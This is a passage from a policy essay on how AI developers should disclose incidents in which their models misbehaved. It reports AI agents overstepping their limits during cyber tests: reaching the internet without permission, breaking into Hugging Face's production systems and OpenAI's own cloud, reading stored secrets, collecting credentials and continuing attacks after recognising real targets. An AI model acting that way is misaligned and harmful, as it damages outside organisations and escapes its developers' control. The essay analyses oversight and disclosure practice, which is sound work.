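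That speed helped, because the announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. Of all these cases, this is probably the best evidence for early public disclosure, since a private message to Hugging Face would not have prompted that search.

OpenAI's first account left out important facts. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted the company on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. A month earlier, another team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised server offline, but it resumed cyber tests two days later. The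 agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

The most damaging delay was therefore inside OpenAI. The company says its incident response leaders did not understand how significant the agents' communications were at the time, and that in hindsight some early signs could have triggered a faster response. A developer of a restricted model could have the same problem if a support engineer notices an odd login and never tells the security team.

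Anthropic publicly disclosed its incidents six days after finding them, and tried to warn the affected organizations three days before the disclosure. Warning the organizations first makes sense because they could change their passwords before strangers began looking for them.

The correction of 9 September added a fourth incident, from January, so the problem had begun at least three months earlier than Anthropic first thought. In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped attacking after identifying its target as real. In September, Anthropic reported that when it restarted the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases. The model may therefore have stopped the first time only by chance.

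Anthropic blamed haste for both the incomplete search and its overconfident account of what its models believed. This is a reason to wait, mainly before explaining incidents rather than before disclosing them. The three incidents it disclosed in July were real, and the organizations involved needed to know. Anthropic could have published on the same day, said that it had found at least three incidents, and waited to describe what the models believed.

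"At least" matters because a search can miss incidents. If a search catches 80% of incidents and finds three, a reasonable estimate of the total is 3 ÷ 0.8, or 3.75, and there is roughly an even chance that it missed one or more. Anthropic's detection rate is unknown, but a first search done in two days is unlikely to have caught nearly everything.

### What Congress asked for

Rep. Greg Casar and 21 other House members signed a letter asking Anthropic to release its logs and answer 17 questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The questions included whether Anthropic believed it had identified every unauthorized action its models took, on what basis it could assure the public that no comparable incident remained undiscovered, and what it still did not know.

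These were good questions, but Casar (2026) wrote on 2 September that Anthropic had not fully answered most of them or released the logs. He asked again what period, models and kinds of test the search had covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later.

Anthropic discovered in August that its search had missed some transcripts, but it does not appear to have said on which day. The public cannot tell whether it knew this when it replied to Congress on 24 August. If it did, it should have said so then, even if it had not yet searched the missing transcripts.

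OpenAI had not disclosed a separate incident at all. On 4 September, a group called Nightingale Collective reported finding about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-used German wiki, and OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face incident.

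OpenAI said it had treated the wiki posts as misalignment, meaning that its models had behaved in ways it did not intend, and not as a security incident. It also said that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting such cases (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior.

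How a company classifies an incident can determine whether anyone outside hears about it. If a contractor lets friends use a restricted model to build websites, the developer might file this as a breach of its usage policy and never tell the people who handle security disclosures. It would be safer to decide in advance to send them every case in which the model completed an answer for an outsider, whatever the outsider did with it.

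### What publishing the logs would settle

Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the three incidents. Casar wanted the company's logs because, he pointed out, nobody outside it could test this claim without them. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three. Outsiders with the full transcripts could try to repeat that test, and could check when each model first encountered signs that its target was real and what it did next.

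Logs of known incidents cannot show that there were no others. Outsiders would need to know which records existed, which ones the developer searched, and how, to judge whether the search was complete. The developer can describe this without publishing transcripts, and for a claim of unauthorized access the description may be more useful than the logs.

Giving a few investigators access is a compromise, and its value depends on what they can see. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face incident, but Casar (2026) objected that six days of supervised access was not public release. The investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first use of the message board in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Casar's objection to these dates is stronger than his demand for full publication,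 because OpenAI could have extended the period without making anything public.

Publishing full logs could do real damage. OpenAI's agents had read 956 stored secrets in the company's systems, and the model in Anthropic's fourth incident had collected credentials and read one person's private information. A company can remove such details, but it may miss some among millions of lines. Readers could also learn from the logs how to exploit flaws that nobody has fixed. Anthropic said it withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organizations. But in September it published the one that concerned it most, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library, so careful release is at least sometimes possible.

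The logs of a restricted model would be even more sensitive. Project Glasswing's partners use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, so their prompts and the model's answers may describe flaws they have not yet fixed. Publishing the logs to show that an outsider did little harm could give everyone else much more dangerous information.

A developer could instead publish request metadata for the suspicious account, such as times, models, results and answer lengths. A claimant or journalist could compare the entries with their own records. The developer should leave out other accounts' traffic, because there are only about 50 approved organizations and readers could identify some of them from their working hours. It could give each partner the entries for that partner's account, as Okta did for its customers in 2022. It could also publish a hash of the complete log on the day of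 its first statement, so a court or auditor could check the log against it later.

Disclosure can protect evidence even if the company publishes no logs, because officials have to know about an incident before they can demand evidence about it. The Next Web reports that 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face hack, and Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena.

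### Saying what the search covered

Companies often use "no evidence" to describe several different situations. The table shows how each should change the estimate of someone who initially sees a 20% chance that an outsider used a restricted model.

| Finding | What the developer did | Probability of access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Not examined | Nobody searched the relevant records | Still 20% |
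| No evidence of access | It searched, but would have caught only half of such cases | About 11% |
| Evidence of no access | It matched every completed answer to an approved person, and would have caught 98% of cases | About 0.5% |

A developer that has examined nothing can truthfully say it has found no evidence, so the statement means little unless the developer describes its search. A developer should not claim "evidence of no access" while a cloud platform or vendor still holds records the developer has not seen.

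OpenAI's update of 28 July was vague in another way. OpenAI said that, based on its review to date, it had not identified any other activity at the "level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face intrusion. "To date" is a useful qualification, but OpenAI did not say which records it had reviewed, for what period, or how serious an event had to be to reach that level. It did mention that models had used a few exposed accounts on other services. The following month, it reported that agents had gained administrator access to part of its own cloud systems on 19 July. OpenAI may have meant the July statement to cover only other companies' systems, but readers could not tell.

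Journalists can also drop such qualifications. Anthropic said in September that its wider search had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". Muncaster reported that the company had found no additional cases, which would rule out less serious ones too. A company can make this less likely by stating separately whether it found any less serious cases.

Anthropic's April statement on Mythos Preview would have been more useful if it had described the search. A developer in that position could publish something like the following, in which all the details are invented:

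> The company has searched its request logs for Model R from 1 March to 22 April, covering its own API and two of the three cloud platforms that offer the model. It looked for answers sent to unapproved accounts and for approved accounts used from unfamiliar addresses. It found that one contractor's login, used from an unfamiliar address, received 212 answers between 7 and 21 April, and it has disabled that login. The company has not yet seen the third platform's records or the vendor's sign-in records. It does not know who sent the requests, or whether anyone reached the model by another route. It has not checked whether the same login opened other restricted models. It no longer has the text of any prompts from before 23 March. It will publish an update by 6 May.

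This statement does not name the vendor or the contractor, who may be the victim of a theft. It gives approved users of the third platform a reason to check their own logs, and it lets a claimant who says they used the model in February see that the search did not cover that month.

But an intruder can read it too, and learn that nobody has checked the third platform. The developer could avoid this by telling its partners about the gap at once and saying publicly only that its search is incomplete. It could publish the full version after securing the third platform, which might take a few days.
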